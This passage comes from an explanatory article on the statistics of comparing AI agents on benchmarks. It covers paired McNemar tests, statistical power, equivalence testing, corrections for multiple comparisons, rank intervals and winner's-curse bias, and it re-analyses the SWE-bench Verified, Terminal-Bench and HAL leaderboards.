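Dong and colleagues report that their test detects a difference of about 6.3 points with 80% power on the full SWE-bench Verified. The test corrects for comparing every pair in the top ten, so this figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. For a single pair with 12% of tasks discordant, Connor's formula gives a detectable difference of 4.3 points on 500 tasks.

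Power falls gradually as the true difference shrinks below the minimum detectable difference. A true difference about 70% as large as the minimum still has roughly a 50% chance of reaching significance. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a difference of that size is about 14.5 points, close to the gap between the $170.78 run and the $34.16 run. If the true difference between those two agents equals the observed one, a test on 48 new tasks would have about a 50% chance of detecting it.

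### Where the figure of 734,000 tasks comes from

Neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified are often a single task apart, which is 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues calculated that detecting such a gap at a score of about 75% would take roughly 734,000 tasks per agent. The number is correct for the design it describes, in which each agent attempts its own random sample of tasks:

n per agent = 7.85 · [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / δ².

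With scores of 75.0% and 75.2%, the expression in square brackets is about 0.374. When both agents attempt the same tasks, it is replaced by the discordant share, the fraction of tasks on which they disagree. If they disagree on 12% of tasks, the requirement falls to about 235,000 tasks, less than a third as many. That is still hundreds of times the size of SWE-bench Verified, so adding tasks of the same kind is not a practical way to establish a 0.2-point difference between coding agents.

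Liu and colleagues also give a paired figure of about 26,000 tasks, but they warn against comparing it with the 734,000. The paired figure assumes a gap of two tasks in 500, with 54 discordant tasks, and a benchmark just large enough for the expected lead to reach significance. Half of all repetitions would produce a smaller lead than expected, so the power is only 50%. Reaching 80% power would take about 53,000 tasks.

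*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, using 40 comparisons among five language models on question-and-answer tests. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala checked the paired formula by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the recommended size from the real results of three pairs of models. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws.

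Kotawala also describes a mistake that leads to benchmarks half the necessary size. Several popular calculators, including G*Power and a standard R package, can report a sample size from a formula that leaves out a factor of two. Users make the mistake when they multiply that output by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. An evaluator can avoid the problem by entering the discordant shares into a calculator made for McNemar's test.

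### Significant results from small benchmarks exaggerate

When power is low, looking only at significant results also inflates the apparent difference between A and B. On 50 tasks, the exact test requires an observed lead of at least 12 points for significance. If A is truly 5 points better than B, its lead can reach significance only when chance has more than doubled it.

The table shows the size of this effect on 50 tasks. The calculation follows the method SAS describes for the exact test, which averages the probability of a significant result over every possible number of discordant tasks, weighted by how likely each number is.

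| True difference | Discordant share | Power | Average observed lead when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20% | 7% | 17 points |
| 10 points | 20% | 24% | 18 points |
| 20 points | 30% | 70% | 23 points |

A significant result on 50 tasks looks much the same whether the true difference is 5 points or 10. If the true difference is 5 points, the result overstates it by a factor of more than three, and about one significant result in 60 favours the worse agent. At 20 points, the test has reasonable power and the overstatement is modest.

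Sethi's design has the same weakness. With 60 tasks and every discordant task in A's favour, a true 5-point improvement has a 7.9% chance of reaching significance. When it does, the observed improvement averages 11 points. Sethi overstates the problem by calling true effects below 10 points "unreachable" in this design, since the test will occasionally detect them, though only in samples that make them look larger than they are.

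The bias comes from selecting results by their significance. Without that selection, the observed difference is right on average, however few tasks there are. A developer who tries many small changes to a scaffold and announces only the significant ones should expect most of those gains to shrink on new tasks. Publishing every comparison with its interval removes this source of exaggeration.

Inflated differences also lead developers to make the next study too small. Suppose a developer observes an 18-point lead with 20% of the tasks discordant. Using those numbers in Connor's formula gives a sample size of fewer than 50 tasks. If the true difference is 10 points, the follow-up needs about 155 tasks, and a developer who runs fewer than 50 will probably conclude that the first result failed to replicate. Planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision is safer.

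Calculating a study's power from its own observed difference adds no information, because the result depends almost entirely on the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%. In Kotawala's example, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a chi-square p-value of 0.049. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would have taken about twice as many questions.

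### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

When power is low, a non-significant result doesn't show that a cheap agent performs as well as an expensive one. Suppose two agents attempt the same 50 tasks, and each solves five that the other fails. Their scores are identical and the p-value is 1, but the 90% interval for the difference extends about 10.4 points in each direction, so either agent could be 10 points better.

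To support a claim that two agents perform equally well, the evaluator first has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The margin depends on how the agent will be used. A company might accept an agent whose success rate on bug reports is 5 percentage points lower if it costs a fifth as much, but not if it costs the same. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to cover the difference between almost any two agents.

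The standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, reverses the usual starting assumption that the agents perform equally. The evaluator assumes instead that they differ by at least the margin and checks whether the data contradict this. With a margin of 10 points, the evaluator tests the assumption that the cheap agent is at least 10 points worse, and separately the assumption that it is at least 10 points better. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can declare the agents equivalent within 10 points. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the true difference can lie outside the margin on only one side, so the risk of a false claim is still at most 5%.

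For example, suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks. The expensive agent solves nine that the cheap agent fails, and the cheap agent solves seven that the expensive agent fails. The cheap agent therefore trails by 2 points, with a paired standard error of 4.0 points. For the first test, the observed difference is 8 points above −10, or 2.0 standard errors, which gives p = 0.023. For the second, it is 12 points below 10, or 3.0 standard errors, which gives p = 0.001. The agents are equivalent within 10 points, and the 90% interval, from −8.6 to 4.6, falls inside that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the first p-value rises to 0.23, and the tests no longer show equivalence.

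Often only one side matters. A company that wants to save money doesn't mind if the cheap agent is better, so it can run the first test alone, which is called a non-inferiority test. In the example, the cheap agent passes this test with a margin of 10 points but not 5.

Demonstrating equivalence usually takes more tasks than detecting a difference of the same size. If the agents are truly equal, 80% power with margin M requires about 8.56 · ψ/M² tasks for equivalence and 6.18 · ψ/M² for non-inferiority.

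| Margin | Discordant share | Tasks for equivalence | Tasks for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30% | 64 | 46 |
| 10 points | 20% | 171 | 124 |
| 5 points | 15% | 514 | 371 |
| 2 points | 12% | 2,570 | 1,855 |

The required number of tasks rises quickly if the cheap agent is slightly worse. With a margin of 5 points and a true deficit of 2, showing non-inferiority takes about 1,030 tasks, compared with 371 if the agents are equally accurate, because the true deficit is only 3 points from the margin.

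A large sample can make a difference statistically significant even when it is too small to matter, but it can also support a claim of no meaningful effect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) used 14,618 trials to test whether emotional narratives change language models' decisions. It treated effects smaller than 3 points as negligible and observed an effect of 0.3 points. If the trials were independent and split evenly between two conditions, the 90% interval extends about 1.3 points on either side of that estimate, well inside the 3-point margin. The paper gives two minimum detectable effects for the same data, 2.2 and 1.6 points. The larger one matches an even split into two groups, while the smaller one would require 14,618 trials in each group.

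Agent benchmarks rarely come close to that size. Srinivasan and Menzies checked which pairs of runs on SWE-bench Verified Mini had a 90% bootstrap interval entirely within 10 points of zero. Only 4.8% did (about 27 of 561), although the exact test failed to separate more than a third of the pairs even without a correction. Most of the pairs it failed to separate have therefore not been shown to be similar either. For example, with the 9-to-2 split used earlier to illustrate the $34.16 run's deficit, the 90% interval puts that run between 4 and 25 points behind.

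On TAU-bench Airline, 0.2% of pairs met the 10-point standard, compared with 47.8% on AssistantBench and 75.7% on SciCode. Agents' scores are close together on the last two benchmarks, which makes equivalence more plausible, but bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow when two agents' results differ on few tasks. If one agent solves one task that the other fails, and they agree on the other 32, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 9.1 points and the pair counts as equivalent. But the exact one-sided 95% upper limit for the share of tasks that only the first agent solves is 13.6%, so a difference of more than 10 points is still possible.

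Even perfect agreement on a small set of tasks doesn't rule out a real difference. Sethi compared a small language model with and without a checking step on 30 household tasks in a text game, with three runs each. The checking step used more than four times as many calls to the model, and all 90 outcomes were the same with and without it. Only 26 of the 30 tasks were distinct. If the checking step changed the outcome on 10.9% of tasks of this kind, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no change on 26 of them. The checking step could therefore help or hurt by up to about 11 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind.

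## What changes when many agents are compared at once?

A test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a single comparison. Comparing every pair of k agents takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten agents require 45, and the 34 runs that Srinivasan and Menzies analysed on SWE-bench Verified Mini require 561.

Suppose ten agents are equally good, and an evaluator tests all 45 pairs with a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. On average, 2.25 pairs will look different. The chance of at least one false positive is about 63%, based on a calculation with the bell curve. It would be 90% if the tests were independent, but each agent appears in nine of them. With 34 equally good agents, there are 561 pairs and an average of 28 false positives, and at least one is nearly certain. The exact McNemar test produces fewer false positives because it is conservative on small benchmarks.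 At the average rate of 2.1% that Fagerland and colleagues found, it would still produce about one in 45 pairs and 12 in 561.

### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Corrections for multiple comparisons limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant.

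The table compares four agents, A to D, ordered by score. It shows invented p-values for their six pairs, followed by the adjusted values from three methods. A pair differs significantly if its adjusted value is at most 0.05.

| Pair | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| B and D | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| A and C | 0.028 | 0.168 | 0.112 | 0.045 |
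| C and D | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.112 | 0.045 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Significant pairs | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, here six, and caps the result at 1. This is the same as testing each pair at 0.05/6. The family-wise error rate can't exceed 5%, the sum of the six separate risks.

Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on down to one. No adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it, so C and D get 0.112 instead of 3 × 0.030 = 0.090. The method also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, because every rejection before the first false positive is correct and the correction only has to account for the remaining pairs. Holm's method never rejects fewer pairs than Bonferroni's, so it is the better default.

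*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies the same procedure to 27 comparisons, multiplying the p-values by factors from 27 down to 1. The rule that adjusted p-values can't decrease sometimes produces puzzling ties. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes an example comparing nine language models, in which three pairs of neighbours all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies the i-th smallest of the six p-values by 6/i, then works up the list from the largest p-value and lowers any result that exceeds the one below it to match. The adjusted p-value for A and C starts at 0.028 × 6/3 = 0.056 but drops to 0.045, because the next pair, C and D, has 0.030 × 6/4 = 0.045. All four pairs that were significant before the correction remain significant.

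The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Srinivasan and Menzies warn that comparisons which share agents and tasks may not meet this condition. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any kind of dependence, but on this list it would keep only A and D.

### Matching the correction to the claim

If a developer announces that the top agent beats six named rivals, the announcement is wrong if any one of the six comparisons is wrong, so the developer should control the family-wise error rate. The correction should normally cover all pairs of agents, not just those that include the leader, because nobody knew which agent would lead before the scores came in.

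For claims about adjacent ranks, Kotawala tests only neighbouring pairs, which takes nine tests for ten agents, and chooses between this smaller set and all pairs before looking at the p-values. The smaller set is reasonable if the evaluator really tests only neighbours. *evalci* highlights the eight neighbouring pairs among its nine models but corrects for all 36 pairs, on the grounds that unreported comparisons still count.

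Benjamini-Hochberg suits a description of the whole table, where a few errors among many correct statements do little harm. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) uses it on the 36 pairs among nine models, with 156 to 160 tasks per pair. It finds significant differences in 34 pairs, and the other two are pairs of neighbours in the ranking. If the method's guarantee holds, fewer than two of the 34 findings should be false on average. The method does not guarantee a 5% limit on the chance of error for a single striking gap picked from such a table.

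### The price in tasks

In a single comparison, the exact test needs at least six discordant tasks, all favouring the same agent, to reach significance at the 0.05 level. With a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs, the threshold falls to 0.05/45, or 0.0011, and the minimum rises to 11 tasks. For 561 pairs, the threshold is 0.000089 and the minimum is 15 tasks.

| Comparisons | Discordant tasks needed, all for one agent | Smallest significant lead |
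|---|---|---|
| 1 pair | 6 | 12 points on 50 tasks |
| 9 neighbouring pairs | 9 | 18 points on 50 tasks |
| 45 pairs | 11 | 22 points on 50 tasks |
| 561 pairs | 15 | 31 points on 48 tasks |

The requirement rises sharply when the stronger agent fails even a few tasks that the weaker one solves. If there are two such tasks, a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs raises the number of tasks that the stronger agent must solve and the weaker one fail from ten to 17, which is a lead of 30 percentage points on 50 tasks.

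Holm's method still requires the smallest p-value to meet Bonferroni's threshold before any difference counts as significant. Benjamini-Hochberg becomes more lenient as more pairs differ significantly. In the 561 comparisons by Srinivasan and Menzies, it left 40.1% of pairs unresolved, compared with 62.6% for Bonferroni and 36.9% without a correction. So many pairs were significant that its threshold was near 0.03, which a pair can meet with seven discordant tasks if they all favour one agent.

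The number of tasks needed rises slowly with the number of pairs compared. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs requires 2.14 times as many tasks for the same power. The same formula gives about 2.9 times for 561 pairs. To detect a 10-point difference when 20% of tasks are discordant, correcting for 45 pairs raises the requirement from about 155 tasks to about 330.

### Using the dependence between tests

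If an agent is lucky on a benchmark, it will look too good against every other agent, so false positives tend to occur together. The Bonferroni correction adds up the risk of a false positive in each comparison as if these errors never overlapped, so its family-wise error rate is lower than it needs to be.

The step-down max-T permutation test, which Dong and colleagues use for agent leaderboards, estimates the overlap from the data:

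1. For every pair of agents, divide the average difference across tasks by its standard error.
2. Within each task, shuffle the agents' results among the agents. Recalculate all the ratios and record the largest, ignoring signs.
3. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The value that the largest ratio exceeds in 5% of shuffles is the cut-off.
4. Declare every pair above the cut-off significant, set those pairs aside, and repeat with the largest ratio among the remaining pairs. The cut-off falls. Stop when no further pair exceeds it.

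Shuffling results within each task preserves that task's difficulty. Each shuffled set of results still appears in nine comparisons, as in the real data, so false positives still occur in clusters.

For ten equally good agents with equally correlated results, max-T needs only slightly fewer tasks than Bonferroni. Under a bell-curve approximation, its first cut-off is 3.16 standard errors, compared with 3.26 for Bonferroni and 1.96 for a single test, which means about 5% fewer tasks. Max-T saves more if some of the agents are close variants of each other. Bonferroni with the exact McNemar test also allocates part of the error allowance to pairs with fewer than 11 discordant tasks, which could never be significant. Max-T avoids much of this waste.

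The shuffle assumes that all the agents are interchangeable. When Dong and colleagues simulated ten equal agents, which meet this assumption, the test wrongly separated agents in 3% to 6% of cases. If a table mixes strong and weak agents, the shuffled data represent two strong agents of equal ability less accurately, so the 5% limit is less certain.

Arawjo compared eleven approaches in simulations with three to 20 groups and recommends Romano-Wolf, a relative of this test, for 30 or more items. Below 30 items, or when any agent has fewer than five successes or five failures, he prefers Shaffer's method, which improves on Holm's by ruling out impossible combinations of equal pairs. For example, if A and D differ, at most three of the other five pairs among four agents can be truly equal, so the second multiplier is three instead of five. For intervals that must all be correct at once, he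 recommends Šidák's correction. With 45 pairs and the bell curve, each interval then extends 3.25 standard errors on either side of the difference.

### How tiers depend on the rule

Leaderboards can replace ranks with tiers, groups of agents that a stated rule does not distinguish from the group's leader. Dong and colleagues assign tiers in rank order, starting with the top agent, which leads the first tier. Each later agent joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it becomes the leader of a new tier.

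Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, because "not significantly different" doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. In the example with four agents, the uncorrected tests find no significant difference between A and B or between B and C, but they do find one between A and C. B could share a tier with either A or C, depending on the rule used to assign tiers.

| Rule | Tiers |
|---|---|
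| Walk down from the top, uncorrected | A, B / C / D |
| Walk up from the bottom, uncorrected | A / B, C / D |
| Walk down from the top, Holm | A, B, C / D |
| Compare each agent with its neighbour only, Holm | A, B, C, D |

The last rule puts A and D in one tier, although they differ more clearly than any other pair. Under the third rule, C and D are in different tiers, although Holm's method doesn't find a significant difference between them. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues sorted the top thirty entries into three tiers without a correction and two with Holm's correction. They call the tiers descriptive and say that sharing a tier does not show that entries are equivalent.

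A walk through ten agents makes nine comparisons, but correcting for only those nine is not enough, because each tier's leader is chosen for having the best observed score in its group, and that score is partly luck. In the simulation of ten equal agents, Holm's method applied to only the walk's comparisons produced a false split 11% to 24% of the time. Correcting for all 45 pairs removes this problem.

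### Rank intervals and the chance of being first

A confidence interval for a rank gives the range of positions an agent could hold. The best position is one plus the number of agents that are significantly better than it, and the worst is the total number of agents minus the number that are significantly worse. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, used Tukey's test of all pairs to develop such intervals for hospitals.

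In the example, Holm's method finds that A and B are better than D. It finds the same two differences when it tests the two directions for each pair separately, which guards against declaring the wrong agent better. These differences give rank intervals of 1 to 3 for A and B, 1 to 4 for C, and 3 to 4 for D. There is at least a 95% chance that all four intervals are correct. The agents whose intervals include rank 1, here A, B and C, form a 95% confidence set for the best agent. C is in the top tier under Holm's method, but its interval shows that it could also be last.

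In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) correct for one agent's comparisons at a time. Their method shrinks D's interval to rank 4 alone because it corrects for only D's three comparisons. This suits a reader who cared about D from the start, but they warn that it does not support choosing an agent after seeing the ranking. The R package *csranks* (2024) calculates several kinds of confidence sets for ranks.

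A more common method is to resample the tasks with replacement, rank the agents again each time, and count how often each one finishes first. In *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, the top model came first in 71.2% of resamples and had a 95% rank interval of 1 to 3. The second model came first in 14.3%, with an interval of 1 to 5.

It is easy to read too much into these percentages. If two agents are equally good, the one in the lead will finish first in 75% of resamples on average, because each resample adds new random variation to observed scores that already include the leader's luck. Finishing first in 71% of resamples among 14 models is stronger evidence than 75% between two, but it means a 71% probability of being best only if one assumes beforehand that huge gaps between models are as plausible as tiny ones.

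Bootstrap rank intervals have the same weakness. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, they contained the true ranks 66% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98% for intervals based on tests. Part of the shortfall comes from a strict definition, under which two models tied for first both hold ranks 1 and 2, and an interval must include both ranks. But Al Mohamad and colleagues report that bootstrap intervals also fail when models are nearly tied, which is the case that matters at the top of a leaderboard.

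*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) groups models into tiers so that the bootstrap rank intervals within each tier all share at least one rank. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries with the default 80% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals, so a count of "leading" agents means little without the confidence level.

### The winner's score is too high

The top-ranked agent's score also tends to be too high. Each agent's score is right on average, but the agent that ranks first is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky.

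Suppose ten equally good agents attempt the same 50 tasks, and any two of them disagree on 20% of the tasks. Each score is the sum of a part that all the agents share, which depends on how hard the tasks happened to be, and a part specific to that agent. Subtracting one score from another cancels the shared part and leaves the two agents' specific parts. This difference has variance ψ/n, where ψ is the share of tasks on which the two agents disagree and n is the number of tasks. Each specific part has half that variance, so its standard deviation is √(ψ/(2n)) = √(0.2/100), or 4.5 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader's score is expected to be 1.54 × 4.5 = 6.9 points too high.

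The best and worst of these ten identical agents would differ by about 14 points, or seven tasks, on average. The next table gives the leader's expected excess for other cases.

| Equally good agents | 50 tasks, 12% discordant | 50 tasks, 20% discordant | 50 tasks, 30% discordant | 500 tasks, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 5.2 points | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
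| 10 | 5.3 points | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 34 | 7.3 points | 9.4 points | 11.5 points | 3.0 points |

The excess is measured against generalized accuracy. If the agents are perfectly repeatable, the leader really is better on these 50 tasks, but its advantage will disappear on other tasks. The excess is smaller when one agent is truly well ahead, because it would have won without luck.

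Xu and colleagues estimate the excess for real leaderboards. They draw a random sample of m tasks, with replacement, from the benchmark's N tasks. They use an m smaller than N (33 when N is 50) because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when agents are nearly tied. They then find the agent with the highest score on the sample and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its sample score. They average this difference over thousands of samples and multiply by √(m/N), because luck has more effect in smaller samples.

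On the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks, this correction lowers the top score among seven models from 69.0% to 65.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, it lowers the top score by only 0.9 points. That is still more than the median gain of 0.8 points across the 13 times the benchmark's top score rose in 2025.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing winners on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average size of the winner's bias from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes little of the ordinary uncertainty. They add that it may overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as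 the noise.

A developer who can afford new tasks has a simpler remedy, which is to test the winner on those and report that score.

### When one comparison was named in advance

Suppose a company writes down before any runs that it will compare its current agent with one candidate. The candidate solves nine tasks that the current agent fails, and the current agent solves one that the candidate fails, which gives p = 0.021. Eight other agents are on the same leaderboard. Should the company correct for all 45 pairs among the ten agents?

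There is a strong case against correcting here, because the eight other agents provide no evidence about these two and the company didn't pick the pair for its large gap. Correcting would also make a small benchmark unlikely to detect even a large difference between them. On 50 tasks, with a true difference of 20 points and 30% of tasks solved by only one of the two agents, a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs cuts the exact test's power from 70% to 18%.

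Corrections can also make the significance of a difference between two agents depend on how many other agents are compared. With ten agents, an 11-to-0 split between two of them is significant (p = 0.00098, against a threshold of 0.00111). Adding an eleventh agent raises the number of pairs to 55 and lowers the threshold to 0.00091, so the same split is no longer significant. Which tests count as one set is partly a matter of choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* treats the 27 comparisons for each of two automated graders as separate sets, so adding the second grader did not change the first one's results.

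The argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is that outsiders can rarely verify which comparison an evaluator planned to make. Almost any pair looks like a natural choice once the results are in, and a developer who tested ten agents can sincerely remember caring most about the winner. A dated public plan resolves this problem if it names the two agents, the tasks and the test. Without one, readers should assume that the comparison was chosen from all the available pairs.

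The company can also name one agent in its plan and claim that it will beat all nine others. It can make this claim without a correction if the agent wins all nine tests at the 5% level. The claim is false only if some rival is at least as good, and the test against that rival already limits the risk of a false claim to 5%. The company can report its planned comparison without a correction and apply Holm's method or max-T to the rest of the table, as long as it identifies which result was the planned one.

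## How much of published agent rankings survives these tests?

Researchers who re-analysed public agent leaderboards in 2026 found that, on most of them, neighbouring entries rarely differ significantly but entries far apart often do.

### The top of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench's maintainers publish each submission's result on every task, so outsiders can run paired tests. Liu and colleagues downloaded these results on 30 July 2026 and compared each of the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified with the next one down. The exact McNemar test found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't change this, because the smallest p-value was 0.545. Entries two to five places apart didn't differ significantly either.

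The top thirty scores run from 79.2% down to 70.4%, a range of 44 tasks, so neighbours are on average one and a half tasks apart. The median pair of neighbours has 61 tasks that only one of the two agents solved. With 61 such tasks, an agent must lead by at least 17 tasks (3.4 points) to be significantly better, which on average means ranking about eleven places higher.

Of the 435 possible pairs among the top thirty, 194 (45%) differ significantly without a correction for multiple comparisons, and 41 (9%) still do after Holm's correction. Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against the Bonferroni threshold for 435 pairs. At that threshold, the required lead rises from 17 tasks to about 31, so most of the surviving pairs must come from opposite ends of the list.

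Other analyses of the same leaderboard used different methods and also found that the top ten were close. Dong and colleagues analyzed the ranking of 1 September 2026, in which the top ten span 3.6 points. None of the 45 pairs of entries differed significantly after Holm's correction, and their max-T test put all ten entries in one tier. The number of tiers is uncertain, however, because 59% of their resamples of the tasks produced two tiers.

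In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) gave each of the benchmark's twelve Python projects equal weight, so that Django, which supplies nearly half the tasks, no longer dominated the score. A pair counted as settled only if the gap between its scores was at least 2 points and the interval for that gap excluded zero. Five of the 45 pairs in the top ten met this standard, and a sixth was precise enough but depended on the weighting. With wider intervals that had to hold for all 45 pairs at once, no pair could be distinguished. Equal weighting also moved the third-placed entry to first, even though its score fell from 78.8% to 78.0%, while one of the two tied leaders fell from 79.2% to 76.8%. The intervals for both new scores extend about 7 points or more on each side, so the new order is no better established than the old one.

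Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks behind the ranking of 27 February 2026. The two tied leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%.

These analyses are less independent than they look, because they all use the same published results and the top of the table barely changed between February and September. Their agreement shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on one statistical method, but results from new tasks or new runs would be stronger evidence. Each entry has only one published run, and the median gap between neighbouring entries is one task, or 0.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points across full runs of the same agent on these 500 tasks, although they used weaker models.

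### Other leaderboards

SWE-bench has several other sets of tasks, called splits. Liu and colleagues repeated their test on each split with published task-level results.

| Split | Tasks | Entries compared | Range of scores | Neighbouring pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 points | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 0 of 11 |
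| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 14 of 23 |

On the Test split, the median gap between neighbours is 42 tasks, or 1.8 points. The larger gaps and the larger number of tasks both make neighbours easier to separate. If neighbours disagreed on 12% of tasks, as they do on Verified, a lead of about 35 of the 2,294 tasks would be significant, so 42 would be enough. On 500 tasks, the same 1.8-point gap is a lead of nine, well short of the 17 required.

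Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much smaller, with 89 tasks, but its leaderboard requires at least five runs of each. Among its 26 agents, a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks separates only one of the 25 pairs that are next to each other in the ranking. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all score between 62% and 67%. Yet about 77% of all 325 possible pairs differ significantly after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

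The other 23% of pairs are unresolved because the test failed to find a difference. This does not show that they are statistically equivalent, and some may differ by several points.

Dong and colleagues examined the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 separately, using 61 submissions after removing three flagged for cheating. The top ten formed one tier, and none of their 45 pairs differed significantly after Holm's correction. On OSWorld-Verified, only seven of the top ten agents had task-level results. Those seven formed two tiers, with two agents ahead of five that did not differ significantly from one another. No two agents adjacent in rank differed significantly on either benchmark.

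Srinivasan and Menzies covered the widest range of benchmarks, with 5,371 pairs of runs from seven of HAL's leaderboards. They counted repeated runs of the same agent as separate entries.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs compared | Unresolved, no correction | Unresolved, Benjamini-Hochberg | Unresolved, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 15 | 21.0% | 21.9% | 36.2% |
| GAIA | 165 | 35 | 31.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
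| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 34 | 36.9% | 40.1% | 62.6% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 61 | 58.7% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 47 | 68.1% | 79.8% | 96.4% |
| SciCode | 65 | 38 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, about 30% of all pairs differ significantly. The share ranges from none on SciCode and AssistantBench to nearly four in five on USACO.

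Srinivasan and Menzies also tested whether more expensive runs were detectably better. For each benchmark, they listed the runs that no cheaper run equalled or beat, in order of cost, and compared each run with the next one on the list. Of the 35 comparisons, 27 were unresolved. All four on USACO were significant, but only four of the 31 on the other six benchmarks were. A buyer who moves up one step on the list therefore usually has no firm evidence that the more expensive agent is better.

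### Why the leaders tie

If every agent in a comparison solves a task, or every agent fails it, that task cannot affect their order. Liu and colleagues therefore count only the remaining tasks. For a set S of agents, the effective number of tasks is

n_eff(S) = the number of tasks that at least one agent in S solves and at least one agent in S fails.

This number depends on the agents compared as well as the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, it falls quickly towards the top of the ranking.

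| Entries compared | Tasks all of them solve | Tasks none of them solves | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 134 | – | – | 468 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

For two agents, the effective number is the number of discordant tasks. Removing agents from a set can never raise the effective number, so the decline in the table does not by itself show that the leaders are alike. A better check is to compare the results with those expected from independent agents. Two independent agents that each solved 396 of the 500 tasks would disagree on about 165 tasks, compared with the 36 observed. For ten independent agents with the top ten's average score of 77.3%, the effective number would be about 460, compared with the 164 observed.

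Liu and colleagues also measure how far one agent's successes contain another's, which they call nesting. If A is the stronger agent and B the weaker one, the nesting coefficient is

(tasks that both solve) / (tasks that B solves).

One measure of overlap between entries A and B is the share of B's solved tasks that A also solved. For the top two entries, it is 378/396, or 95.5%. Among the 16 entries that solved at least 370 tasks, the median is 93.5%. If A's successes were scattered at random over the benchmark, the expected share would be A's own score, which gives a median of 77.4% for these entries.

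However, some tasks are easier than others for any agent, which is enough to make two agents' successes overlap more than random scattering would predict. Nesting exceeds the random baseline by even more among entries that solved only 100 to 199 tasks (71.2% against 37.0%), so the overlap is not limited to the leaders. Human estimates of difficulty fit this explanation. Before any of these agents existed, annotators estimated how long each task would take a programmer. They estimated under 15 minutes for 49% of the 285 tasks that the whole top ten solves, compared with 14% of the 51 that none of them solves.

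The benchmark can't separate the leaders because their leads, typically one task out of 61, are tiny compared with the number of tasks on which their results still differ. Liu and colleagues attribute the ties to nesting, which is misleading because, for a given lead, more overlap makes a paired test more sensitive.

The leads may be small partly because many top entries use the same models. In the February ranking used by Xu and colleagues, three of the top seven ran on Claude Opus 4.5 with different scaffolds. Each of the top ten still has solvable tasks left, since each fails more than a fifth of the benchmark and, according to Dong and colleagues, together they solve 91% of it.

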